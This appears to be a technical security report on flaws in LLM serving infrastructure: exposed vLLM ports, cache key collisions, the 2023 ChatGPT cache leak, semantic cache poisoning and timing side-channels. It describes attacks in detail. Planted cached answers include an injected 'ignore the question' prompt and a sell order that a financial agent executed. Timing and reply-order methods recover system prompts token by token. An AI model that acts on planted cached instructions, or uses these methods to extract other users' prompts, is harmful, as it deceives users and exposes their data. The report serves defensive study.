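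Maintainers often reply to reports of such flaws that internal ports were never meant to be exposed to the internet. vLLM's security page describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network. vLLM's *Security Guide* for version 0.8.5 already contained this warning. Checking every message would slow communication between GPUs, and PyTorch's developers say they left out authorisation for performance reasons.

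By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a stranger can reach it only if somebody changes a setting or forwards the port. Ollama's local interface has no login, so either change gives a stranger full access to the interface. Another company's product can make that change for the user. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a Windows setup for Nvidia's NemoClaw that exposed Ollama in a way that let a malicious web page, opened in the user's own browser, plant lasting instructions in the model.

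vLLM's history supports the maintainers less well. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) concerns a connection for moving KV caches between machines, which unpickled the messages it received. Operators could assign it a private network address with the setting `--kv-ip`, and the documentation told them to keep it on a secured network. But PyTorch ignored the address when it opened the port and listened on every network the machine belonged to. Someone who had followed the instructions could still have exposed the port to the internet, unless a firewall blocked it. The record gives this flaw the same score as the video flaw, 9.8.

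PyTorch's developers said that this behaviour was intentional, but vLLM's developers worked around it in version 0.8.5 by forcing the port to use the private address. They had already fixed a similar vulnerability in version 0.8.0. According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, vLLM's link to Mooncake, another system for sharing KV caches, had also accepted pickled messages on every network. Both fixes suggest that vLLM's developers thought a warning in the documentation wasn't enough.

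The general problem remains, because vLLM uses PyTorch's communication system even on a single machine, and according to vLLM's security page, that system may still listen on every network. An operator could easily believe otherwise after reading *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, a discussion on vLLM's forum where one answer was that the extra sockets "are not exposed for external access". Similarly, the developers describe the optional gRPC interface as private, but it listens on the same network address as the public interface, so opening vLLM to the internet also opens gRPC unless a firewall blocks its port.

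Even the public interface has no API key by default, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. Attackers could also reach the flaws in video and picture decoding through this interface with ordinary requests, so the argument about internal ports doesn't apply to those flaws.

An attacker may get around network isolation by getting a program inside the network to make the connection. A server that fetches any address can be used this way, as can vLLM's optional demonstration tool for running model-written code. The tool runs the code in a container, but by default the container may be able to reach the machine's local network, including unprotected PyTorch ports. A user who gets the model to write the right program could attack those ports from inside.

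Operators can check their exposure without relying on the documentation. They can list every port on which the machine is listening, then try to connect to each from outside the company and from an ordinary office computer. Only the port of the public interface, or of the proxy in front of it, should accept a connection. The test takes a few minutes, but operators have to repeat it after each upgrade, since a new version or a newly enabled feature can open another port.

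## Caches that return the wrong data or accept tampered data

A cache stores the result of earlier work under a lookup key and returns it when a new request produces the same key. If two requests that need different results produce the same key, the second user gets the first user's result. This can expose one customer's data to another even on a server with every unnecessary port closed.

### What each cache uses as its key

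An AI service usually depends on several caches.

| Cache | What it stores | Usual lookup key | What the key may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session cache | Names, login details, chat titles | User or session number | Little, if each reply reaches the right request |
| KV cache | Keys and values for blocks of tokens | Hash of the text so far | The customer, an attached image, the version of the model |
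| Semantic cache | Finished answers | Meaning of the question | Who is asking, and what they may see |
| Package or extension mirror | Copies of published software | Name and version | Whether the contents changed or the publisher withdrew them |

A cache is safe only if its key includes every difference between users that should stop them from sharing an answer. Suppose a claims handler at the insurer asks the assistant which injuries a claimant reported, and the assistant finds the answer in a medical file. If the semantic cache records only the question and the answer, a colleague in marketing who asks the same question receives the saved answer. The assistant doesn't open the file again, so it doesn't check whether the colleague may read it. Adding the user's access rights to the key would prevent this, but the cache would find fewer matches and save less money.

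Mirrors, which companies use to install software quickly and without contacting the public registry each time, have a similar weakness. A mirror that copied LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0 in October could keep serving it after PyPI had blocked it. Checking a recorded hash would detect a changed file but not a withdrawn one, so a mirror also has to remove whatever the registry removes. Extension stores have the same problem, and a tampered extension was found in the marketplace cache of the coding tool Cursor.

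### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

The best-documented cache leak in an AI service came from a faulty library, which its maintainers fixed at the time. OpenAI published a detailed account of the cause.

OpenAI kept user information in Redis, a database that holds its data in memory, so that ChatGPT didn't have to query the main database for every request. The Python server connected to Redis through redis-py, an open-source library that kept a pool of open connections for reuse. Each connection worked like a pair of queues. The server put a request into one queue, took the reply from the other and returned the connection to the pool. It matched replies to requests only by their order.

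Suppose Anna opens her subscription page and closes it immediately. The server has already requested her details from Redis, but it cancels the request before collecting the reply. The connection goes back into the pool with Anna's details still unread. Ben's request uses the connection next, and the server takes the first reply, which is Anna's. In most cases the reply is of the wrong type and causes an error, so Ben has to try again. If he requested the same type of data, the reply looks valid and he sees Anna's details.

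At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused many more requests to be cancelled. Some users then saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The fault may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. that day. This included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

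The 1.2% is an upper estimate of the people at risk. A person's data reached a stranger only if someone else opened a misdirected confirmation email or looked at their own subscription page during those hours, and OpenAI believed this had happened to very few people.

Ben's request contained the correct key, so a better key would not have prevented the leak. OpenAI added a check that the data returned by Redis belongs to the user who requested it. This check catches mix-ups between the cache and the application whatever their cause, but it requires every cached record to include its owner's ID. A library can also close a connection after a cancelled request instead of reusing it, but it then has to open a new one.

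### How vLLM names a block of cached text

vLLM names each block in its KV cache with a hash that depends on all the text before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, tokensᵢ, extra keysᵢ)

H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous block's hash, and tokensᵢ are the tokens in the current block. The extra keys cover anything else that affects the result or is meant to keep customers separate. They can include the hash of an image, the name of an adapter (a small set of added weights that customises the model), and a salt (a value that the operator assigns to one customer or group).

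For example, two letters to the insurer might begin "Dear Sir my roof / leaked during the storm" and "Dear Sir my boiler / leaked during the storm", where each word is one token and the slash separates blocks of four tokens. The first blocks differ, so their hashes differ. The second blocks contain the same words, but their hashes also differ because each includes the hash of the block before it. They should differ, because the model computes different keys and values for "leaked" after "roof" than after "boiler". If each hash covered only its own four tokens, the server would reuse data computed for the roof letter when answering a question about the boiler.

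Chaining also makes salts easy to apply. Adding a customer's salt to the first block changes every later hash, so the customer can't share blocks with anyone who has a different salt. The operator loses the savings from sharing blocks for common text, such as a system prompt.

The scheme works only if different inputs produce different hashes. In early 2025, vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but not designed to prevent deliberate collisions. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, Python 3.12 made this more dangerous by giving None, Python's empty value, a fixed hash. The first block has no predecessor, so vLLM used None in place of the missing hash. Anyone could then reproduce the server's hashes on their own computer and search for a different text with the same hash as a prompt in use.

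An attacker who sent the colliding text first would put that text's keys and values in the cache. The next person to send the genuine prompt would get an answer based partly on the attacker's text. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of only 2.6, because an attack is difficult, requires some access, depends on another user's request and is assumed to reveal nothing confidential to the attacker. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) lists only versions of vLLM before 0.7.2 as affected, so operators running 0.7.2 or later have the fix.

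Version 0.7.2 still used Python's hash function, but it replaced the fixed number with a starting value that differs each time the server runs. This makes collisions much harder to prepare in advance. vLLM's developers later added SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, as an option. It takes slightly longer to compute but gives stronger protection, because nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.

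### A hash too short for its job

Accidental collisions are negligible when hashes are long. If a cache holds a million blocks with evenly spread 64-bit hashes, the chance that any two collide is about one in 37 million. But the cache program LMCache shortened image hashes to 16 bits, which allow only 65,536 values. With 302 images and evenly spread hashes, the chance that at least two images share a hash is about 50%.

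Suppose the insurer's staff upload photographs of damaged cars and always ask for an estimate in the same words. After 1,000 photographs, a new one has roughly a 1.5% chance of matching an older one, and the model could then describe the damage to a different car.

OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 1.1, close to the bottom of the scale, because an attacker would need access to the machine and considerable skill. That rating is fair for an attack, but CVSS doesn't measure how often users would get a wrong result by accident. The record includes no reports of such mistakes, which would be hard to recognise because a wrong description of a photograph looks like an ordinary model error.

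The list of affected versions has also changed. vuln.today's *Lmcache*, a page of machine-written summaries, gives 0.4.6 as the last affected version. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-10813* quotes a project contributor who found the faulty function in every release from 0.3.1 to 0.5.4. A scanner using the older range would miss the flaw in 0.4.7 and several later versions. Version 0.5.5 fixes the flaw but has another that is much more serious.

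### When similar questions share an answer

A semantic cache deliberately lets different questions produce a match. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cache compares the new vector *a* with a stored vector *b*, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

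If the similarity between a new question and a saved one reaches a threshold τ, the cache returns the saved answer. Lowering the threshold saves more money but makes the cache treat more questions as equivalent. "Does our home policy cover flood damage?" and "Does our home policy cover flood damage to a shed?" are close in meaning but may need opposite answers.

The right similarity threshold depends on the embedding model. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, compared 500 questions with rewritten versions. With one embedding model, 99% of the pairs had a similarity of at least 0.84. With another, 99% had a similarity of at least 0.71. An operator who changes the embedding model without adjusting the threshold could therefore lose most of the savings or start returning wrong answers.

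Pairs of unrelated questions were far enough apart not to match. This is weak evidence about accidental errors, since wrong matches are more likely between similar questions, like the one about the shed, than between unrelated ones. An operator can test for such errors by collecting pairs of real questions that differ in one important detail, such as a date or a product name, and checking which pairs match.

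Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that no threshold can remove the problem. Changing one character in the input to a cryptographic hash changes the result completely, which is why collisions are so hard to find. A semantic cache is useful because small changes to the input leave the key almost unchanged, but this also lets an attacker approach a chosen key step by step.

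If a saved answer is correct for a share *c* of incoming questions and the cache returns it for a share *h*, at least 1 − c/h of those matches are wrong. For example, if an answer is correct for 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 5%, at least 60% of the matches are wrong. The formula gives no useful limit when *h* is smaller than *c*, so a cache that returns the answer less often may still return it for the wrong questions.

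### Planted answers

An attacker can exploit a shared semantic cache without breaking into it. The attacker writes a question that makes the model produce a harmful answer and whose vector is close to that of a question other people are likely to ask. The cache stores the answer like any other and returns it to the next person who asks the ordinary question.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 ordinary questions and GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. An automated search added text to malicious prompts until their vectors were close to those of the questions. The ordinary questions retrieved the planted answers 86.9% of the time, and 81.1% of the answers contained the harmful content. Without the added text, none of the questions matched the malicious prompts. The method also worked on semantic caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, with hit rates of 80.6% and 88.3%.

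The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the cache uses. When the researchers prepared their text with a different model, hit rates ranged from 49.8% to 86.9%, depending on how similar the two models were. An attacker can check whether a planted entry works by timing the reply, because cached answers arrive sooner.

In these experiments, the attacker knew the exact question the victim would ask and planted the answer beforehand. A real attacker would have to guess the wording and plant an answer before anyone else asked the question. Common questions are the easiest to guess, but they are also the most likely to have a genuine answer in the cache already. Because entries expire, an attacker could wait for the genuine answer to expire and then plant a false one.

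A bad saved answer does more damage when a program acts on it. Zhang and colleagues built a cache for an AI agent's tool calls and planted entries in it, which reduced the share of correct final answers from 87% to 3.2%. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news. The agent retrieved a saved response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares and carried out the order on the user's account. Operators can prevent this by caching only text and having the agent decide on each action afresh.

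### What protects a semantic cache

Giving every user a separate cache stops one user from planting answers for another. Each cache then receives far fewer questions, so the operator pays to generate the same answer many times. A user can still get a wrong answer if the cache returns the one stored for their earlier, similar question. A cheaper option for the insurer would be a shared cache that only its staff can fill, with checked answers to common questions.

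Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a secret piece of text to every question before computing its vector. This lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, so most attacks still worked. The secret text is easy to add but can't protect a shared cache on its own.

Liang and colleagues compared several filters on four attacks. A perplexity filter measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model, since automatically generated text often looks like nonsense. The attackers in these tests made their text more natural to avoid detection. LaCache, the researchers' own system, checks the answer instead of the question. When a new question matches a saved one, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache returns the saved answer only if it begins similarly.

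The table shows how often a victim's question retrieved a planted answer, counting only cases where the model had produced the harmful answer.

| Defence | Unrelated question with added text | Request to print a given answer | Order to ignore the question | False background information | Harmless rewordings still matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Perplexity of the question | 65% | 87% | 93% | 97% | 95% |
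| Perplexity of question and answer | 52% | 58% | 72% | 41% | 95% |
| Language model as judge | 1% | 47% | 44% | 87% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0% | 4% | 1% | 14% | 93% |

The language model did well on the first attack because the planted question was clearly about something else. The other three attacks were much harder to spot because the malicious question contained the victim's question.

LaCache keeps an estimated 73% to 97% of the savings of an unprotected semantic cache. Attackers who knew how it worked and tried to imitate the beginning of the genuine answer succeeded in no more than 2% of attempts. When they instead asked the model for the correct answer first and the harmful part afterwards, they succeeded in 17% of attempts (34 successes). In 29 of those 34, the victim would have read the correct answer before the harmful text, which often contradicted it.

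The system's mathematical guarantee covers only harmful answers that clearly differ in meaning from the genuine one. A planted answer that gave the insurer's customers 13 days to appeal instead of 30 might pass. Separate caches are safer than any of these filters when a small error in an answer does serious harm.

### The cache server as a target

When several machines share a KV cache, they often reach it through a separate server. An attacker who takes over that server can read or replace every customer's cached data.

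CVE-2026-105192 affected LMCache's multiprocess mode, in which LMCache runs as a separate server that inference workers contact through ZeroMQ. According to The Hacker News, the connection had no login, and the server unpickled part of each message before checking the message's type. Anyone who could connect could therefore run code on the server by sending one message. In the project's official container images, that code ran as root, with full control of the system inside the container.

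The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on October 7, 2026, with a severity score of 9.8. It affected every version from 0.3.9, released a year earlier, and no fix existed at the time. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as the fix on October 16. The new version replaces pickle with a format that accepts only approved data types, and its containers no longer run as root. It also changes the format of messages between machines, so operators should upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

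By default, the server accepted connections only from its own machine. But operators who share a cache between machines have to open the server to a network, and LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, opened it to all networks. Anyone who copied the example was exposed to every program that could reach the port. JFrog pointed out that a firewall reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because any machine still allowed to connect can run code.

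The vuln.today page lists four more related flaws, dated October 7, in LMCache's management interfaces. They affect versions up to 0.5.5 and have scores from 6.9 to 9.3. One let strangers run scripts. Another let them read passwords from the server's environment, delete cached data or reduce a customer's share of the cache until that customer's entries disappeared. The page lists no fixed version for any of the four. The Hacker News reported that test releases of 0.5.6 had stopped exposing one administrative server to the network, which helps but doesn't show that all four flaws are fixed. Operators should check which ports remain open after upgrading.

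OffSeq's *CVE-2026-103764* (2026) describes a critical flaw in Mooncake, another cache program. The flaw, published on October 1, was that the program used a memory address from outside without checking it. vLLM's connection to LMCache had a less serious fault. Before version 0.30.0, released on September 22, the server could crash if it received one badly formed salt, the value that keeps customers' cached data apart.

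Older cache servers are also receiving more attention. In *Keeping up with AI*, Olson, Murphy and Patro (2026) report that Valkey, an open-source offshoot of Redis, published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026. They attribute this nearly fourfold increase in the monthly rate to AI tools that make flaws easier to find. They also argue that some of the earlier advisories were for minor issues, such as a logged-in user crashing the server. Such a user can usually delete or change the cached data anyway, so protecting a cache server depends largely on deciding which programs may send it commands.

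### Higher bills and outages without an attacker

A caching fault can raise costs even when the cache never returns wrong data. Between July 4 and July 10, 2026, an update to LiteLLM disrupted prompt caching for people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through Amazon Bedrock. LiteLLM reports that, for the customers who noticed, the share of requests served from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. Their daily spending rose two to three times for the same work.

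Prompt caching works only if the beginning of a request stays the same. Claude Code can place new system instructions partway through a conversation, but LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 moved them all to the front. Each new instruction changed the start of the request, so the provider had to process the rest of the conversation again.

A rough calculation shows why the bill rose so much. Suppose a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one and the hit rate is the share of input tokens read from the cache. Then 100 input tokens cost as much as 19 new ones at a 90% hit rate, about 60 at 45%, and about 78 at 25%. The two lower rates therefore make input three to four times as expensive. The total bill would rise less because it also includes the model's output, which caching doesn't make cheaper.

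Every request still succeeded and returned a correct answer, so ordinary error monitoring did not detect the fault. Version 1.91.2 fixed it and added tests for it. Operators can catch similar problems sooner with alerts for a sudden fall in the cache hit rate or a rise in the cost per request.

A more serious LiteLLM failure took down one large customer's service in two waves between September 7 and 9. It began with a change on August 24, when a developer added a step to remove passwords from the records LiteLLM keeps of each failed attempt to reach a provider. The step copied each record in full, including the list of earlier records it linked to, so the total roughly doubled with every retry.

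A one-kilobyte record grows to about 34 gigabytes after 25 doublings. The fault caused no visible harm until the customer's model provider kept failing while Redis was unreachable. The provider's failures led to many retries, and the loss of Redis made LiteLLM write the whole record to its log after every request. One process grew to 61 gigabytes, and the operating system shut down dozens of processes to free memory. Thousands of requests failed, and users gave up on tens of thousands more.

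LiteLLM's developers had already fixed the underlying fault on September 3, but only in the next version. On September 5 they declared 1.100.0 stable without the fix, which they added in 1.100.1 on September 9. A company that waited three days before installing 1.100.0 would still have installed the fault.

An earlier LiteLLM fault also came from an attempt to improve how it handled Redis. The gateway kept its connections to Redis and to model providers in the same cache, which by default discarded entries after ten minutes or when it held more than 200. In February 2026, a developer changed the cache to close each connection it discarded. This worked for Redis, but some provider connections were still in use when they were closed, and the requests using them failed. The fault lasted about six days.

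Operators usually test a gateway with all its dependencies working, which would have missed the September failure. A more useful test is to switch off Redis in a trial environment while a simulated provider returns errors, and monitor memory use for an hour or two. The gateway should become slower and more expensive to run but keep responding to requests.

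## Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Even a cache that never returns the wrong data can reveal what its users have sent. A prompt whose opening text is already cached gets a faster reply, so an attacker who shares the cache can time replies to learn whether someone recently sent the same text. This is a side-channel attack, because the information comes from the system's timing rather than its output, and it requires only an ordinary customer account.

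### Why a cached prompt gets a faster answer

The delay that matters is the time to first token, which runs from sending a request to receiving the first piece of the reply. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, model this delay for an uncached prompt as a fixed cost plus a cost for each token. The fixed cost covers work such as splitting the text into tokens and scheduling the request. The cost per token comes from prefill, which the server can skip for tokens it finds in the cache:

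time to first token ≈ a + b × (L − C)

Here *a* is the fixed delay, *b* the time needed to process one token, *L* the length of the prompt, and *C* the number of tokens at its start that are already cached. Cached tokens still take a little time because the GPU has to load their keys and values. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 GPU needs about 0.045 milliseconds to process a new token and less than a hundredth of that to load a cached one.

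The table shows an example with invented numbers: a fixed cost of 50 milliseconds, 0.2 milliseconds per token and a prompt of 3,000 tokens.

| Tokens already in the cache | Tokens to process | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 650 ms |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 350 ms |
| 1,501 | 1,499 | 349.8 ms |
| 2,900 | 100 | 70 ms |

A match of 2,900 tokens saves 580 milliseconds, which a simple program can detect over the internet. That is enough for an attacker to check whether someone sent a particular long document. Recovering unknown text one token at a time requires detecting the 0.2 milliseconds saved by each additional matching token, a difference that ordinary variation in network delay would usually hide.

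In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the timing gap between cached and uncached prompts grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. The gap was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters, and smaller on Nvidia's H100 GPU than on the older A100. On a busy server, requests waited so long in the queue that cached and uncached prompts took about the same time.

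### What a fast answer gives away

Suppose the insurer and a law firm use the same online service to summarise documents. The insurer's staff upload a long draft settlement that the law firm wrote. If the firm uploads the same draft a few minutes later and the summary starts unusually quickly, the firm can conclude that another customer has just processed the draft. The timing doesn't identify that customer, but the firm may be able to guess who it was if few others have a copy.

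Song and colleagues tested a similar situation with a summarising application they built on DeepSeek's commercial service. They used 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and treated any reply that started within two seconds as a sign that the document was cached. This identified 89% of the documents the victim had uploaded and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. False alarms would be a bigger problem for an attacker checking many documents. If the victim had uploaded only one of 200 documents, an attacker who checked them all would expect about ten false alarms.

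A match has to start with the first token, so the attacker must also reproduce whatever the application puts before the document. In this test that happened automatically, because attacker and victim used the same application. It is also easy with coding agents whose opening text is public. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 publicly known openings that Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode put before a user's request. Each contained between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens of fixed instructions and tool descriptions, enough to pass the minimum length for caching, which was 256 or 1,024 tokens on the services the researchers observed.

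The same test can confirm that a supposedly leaked system prompt is genuine, or that a company still uses it.

### An audit of 17 providers

The best evidence on how commercial services shared their caches comes from Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. In September and early October 2024 they tested 22 models from 17 providers. They distinguished three levels of sharing:

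- With per-user caching, only the person who sent a prompt can benefit from it later.
- With per-organisation caching, colleagues under the same billing account share a cache.
- With global caching, all of the provider's customers share one.

For each level, the researchers set up a "victim" and an "attacker" as far apart as that level allows. To test for global caching, for example, they used accounts in different organisations. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent one with the same first 95% and a different ending. For comparison, the researchers also timed new random prompts, which could not be in any cache. The chance that two random prompts shared even their first 15 tokens was less than one in 10²⁵.

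They collected 250 times of each kind, in random order, and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of possible cache hits answered within time *t*, and F_miss(t) is the same share for new prompts. If 80% of possible hits and 10% of new prompts were answered within 300 milliseconds, D would be at least 0.7. Without caching, both groups' response times come from the same distribution, so a large D is unlikely. The test's p-value is the probability of getting a D at least that large by chance.

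The researchers reported caching only if this probability was below one in 100 million. They repeated some tests with the victim sending the prompt 1, 5 or 25 times, because a provider may spread requests over several servers with separate caches. Each extra test adds another chance of a false detection, so they divided the threshold by three. They also halved it where they could use both their own clock and a time reported by the server. Across all 22 models and four rounds of testing, the chance of even one false detection was less than one in a million.

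| Sharing detected | Providers and models |
|---|---|
| Among all customers | Azure and OpenAI (the embedding model text-embedding-3-small); Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate (Llama 3 or 3.1 8B) |
| Within one organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku) and OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |
| No caching detected | Amazon Bedrock, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI and Together AI |

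The researchers detected prompt caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven shared a cache among all customers of at least one model. Anthropic and OpenAI had documented that they shared caches within an organisation, so the researchers didn't count that as a flaw.

The strict threshold does little to prevent missed caches. The timing test detected no caching by DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens that came from the cache. Those counts also confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. The audit can't show whether the other providers in the last row had no cache or one whose effect was too small to detect.

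The test unexpectedly showed that OpenAI's embedding model could share a cache between prompts with the same beginning and different endings. This is possible only if the model processes each token without using the tokens after it. The researchers concluded that the model was a decoder-only Transformer, the same general design as a chat model. OpenAI had not disclosed the embedding model's design.

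The researchers informed the affected providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI had fixed its embedding service by the time the paper appeared.

### What providers now promise

Pennas and colleagues summarise the main providers' documented policies as of late 2026. The cache lifetimes for Anthropic and DeepSeek come from *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), and DeepSeek's sharing policy is as Gu and colleagues recorded it in 2024.

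| Service | Who shares a cache | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation | 5 to 60 minutes |
| Anthropic | One workspace within an organisation | 5 minutes |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription | Not disclosed |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account | 5 minutes |
| Google Vertex AI | One project | 1 minute to 30 days |
| DeepSeek | One user | Hours to days |
| vLLM on the operator's own machines | Everyone, unless the operator changes it | No fixed limit |

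Anthropic used to separate prompt caches only by organisation, but now separates them by workspace, which a company can assign to different teams. According to Sun and colleagues, this change applies only to customers who use Anthropic directly. Caches are still separated by organisation for customers who use Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

None of these policies protects colleagues from one another if they share an account. If the insurer's personnel department and its claims handlers use the same OpenAI organisation, a claims handler could test whether personnel staff had processed a particular document.

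Caches may also behave differently from what providers document. Sun and colleagues directly tested three unnamed providers, and two kept customers' caches separate. At the third, two teams that used the same conversation identifier appeared to share cached tokens. The researchers didn't vary the identifier, so they can't say whether it caused the sharing.

### Gateways that undo the isolation

OpenRouter, a hosted gateway, normally uses its own credentials to contact providers, so all its customers look like one organisation and the provider cannot separate them.

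In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether this lets OpenRouter's customers read each other's caches. Between November 12 and December 8, 2025, he adapted the earlier audit to one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. He sent prompts directly to the provider, through OpenRouter's shared credentials, and through OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key. He timed the replies and checked whether the provider reported any cached tokens.

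| Provider | Directly, two accounts | OpenRouter's credentials, two accounts | Customers' own keys, two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Sharing visible in timing (p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |
| Groq | No sharing detected | Sharing visible in reported tokens but not in timing | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 4.8% of requests reported cached tokens | No sharing detected |

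The OpenAI result is much weaker than the other two. It corresponds to about 12 of 250 requests, and Fahey's rule for a positive result required more than half. But the prompts were random letters that nobody else would have sent, so even a few matches mean some sharing occurred. He reported the problem to OpenRouter on November 14, 2025. The company acknowledged it and asked to see his code, but didn't reply after he gave it access.

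Customers' own keys differ from OpenRouter's in several ways, including the capacity and routes available to them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Sun and colleagues looked for the cause by testing five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. In their test, one customer sent a new prompt, a second customer sent the same prompt, the first repeated it, and the second sent an unrelated one. With separate caches, only the third request should have cached tokens. When both customers used the same OpenAI credential, the reported counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 in every gateway. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's service. Giving each customer a separate credential, with nothing else changed, stopped the sharing in the two gateways where the researchers tried it.

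None of the five gateways assigned each customer a separate provider credential by default. This also affects the insurer's own LiteLLM gateway, where virtual keys give each team a separate budget, but the teams' prompts still reach the provider under the same identity and can share a cache.

The researchers also examined 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter, chosen by traffic in the week ending August 1, 2026. They found sharing between accounts for 12 models and got inconclusive results for 11. For another, they found no sharing on the one route they tested. They did not test the other four. The 12 models received about a third of the traffic to the closed models in the sample but only 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic. The problem was still present nine months after Fahey's first report, though it is unclear how much of the service it affects.

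A large gateway can't simply obtain a separate credential for every customer, because Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation and OpenAI doesn't let its customers buy additional organisations themselves. The gateway must therefore attach a customer identifier that the provider uses when it looks up cached text, and every later component has to preserve that identifier. In one gateway, Sub2API, the code for Grok models kept customers apart, but the general code for OpenAI-style services did not.

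### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

An attacker can confirm a guess about a whole document only if they already have the document. Recovering unknown text is harder, but prefix matching can let the attacker guess it one token at a time. Suppose an eight-digit claim number follows a known opening, each digit is one token, and the cache can match a single token. Guessing the whole number at once could take 100 million attempts, but if a faster answer confirms each correct digit separately, 80 attempts are enough.

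Song and colleagues tried to recover system prompts from a chatbot they ran on a local network with SGLang. Their attacker could send prompts without the chatbot's usual wrapping, get the system prompt cached again when needed, and clear the cache between attempts. The attacker also had a large collection of similar system prompts for training a model to suggest likely next words.

The attacks recovered tokens with 89.0% accuracy, using an average of 111 requests per recovered token. That accuracy is per token, and most prompts remained largely unknown. Among the 200 targets, the 100 most successful attacks recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens. The best recovered 81 tokens, a long paragraph of instructions for a travel assistant, after 10,260 requests. The main obstacle was predicting unusual wording, since the attacker gave up on a token after 80 guesses.

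*I Know What You Asked*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes an attack that uses the order of replies. According to Song and colleagues, it exploits an SGLang scheduling rule that serves requests with longer cached prefixes first. An attacker can therefore send several guesses together and see which one the server answers first, without measuring small time differences. Chu and colleagues list its success rates as 99% for a user's input, 98% for a template and 95% for a whole prompt, at 148 to 306 requests per token.

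Yan and Zhang compared the two approaches on three models. A timing attack that guessed the next token succeeded 92% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter model but only 6% of the time against a 1.8-billion-parameter model. OptiLeak, a newer attack based on reply order, succeeded 68 to 82% of the time on all three. Using a small or fast model is therefore a poor defence if the scheduler favours cached prompts.

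A semantic cache creates a larger timing difference because a match skips the whole computation, not just prefill. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell when a victim had asked about a particular person and medical condition. The attacker detected 81.4% of such questions with one request and 95.4% with five, even when the victim's wording differed from the attacker's.

### Noise, eviction and rate limits

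Gu and colleagues doubted that anyone could recover prompts from a real service, and they judged the attack by Song and colleagues unlikely to be a practical threat at the time. They couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong token ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache and makes it look correct the next time.

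Network noise is much less of a problem for an attacker who only wants to know whether someone sent a long text. The audit ran over the internet and still found clear timing differences. Its accuracy was high and stable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but fell towards chance for very short ones. More than half of the services also reported their own processing time, often in undocumented parts of the response, so an attacker can exclude network delay from the measurement. Pennas and colleagues showed that heavy load can hide the difference, but an attacker can wait until load drops.

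Many providers also report the number of cached tokens so that customers can check their discounts. An attacker can read this number instead of timing responses. Using these counts, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words through a commercial gateway route. They had planted the text themselves and chosen each word from a list of four, so there were only 65,536 possible answers. Recovering a stranger's prompt would be much harder, but the result shows that timing noise doesn't protect a service that reports exact counts. Rounding the counts would make the attack harder.

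Cache eviction, the removal of old entries to make room, limits slow attacks. Yan and Zhang give the chance that an entry survives *k* requests sent at intervals of Δt as

P ≈ e^(−λkΔt)

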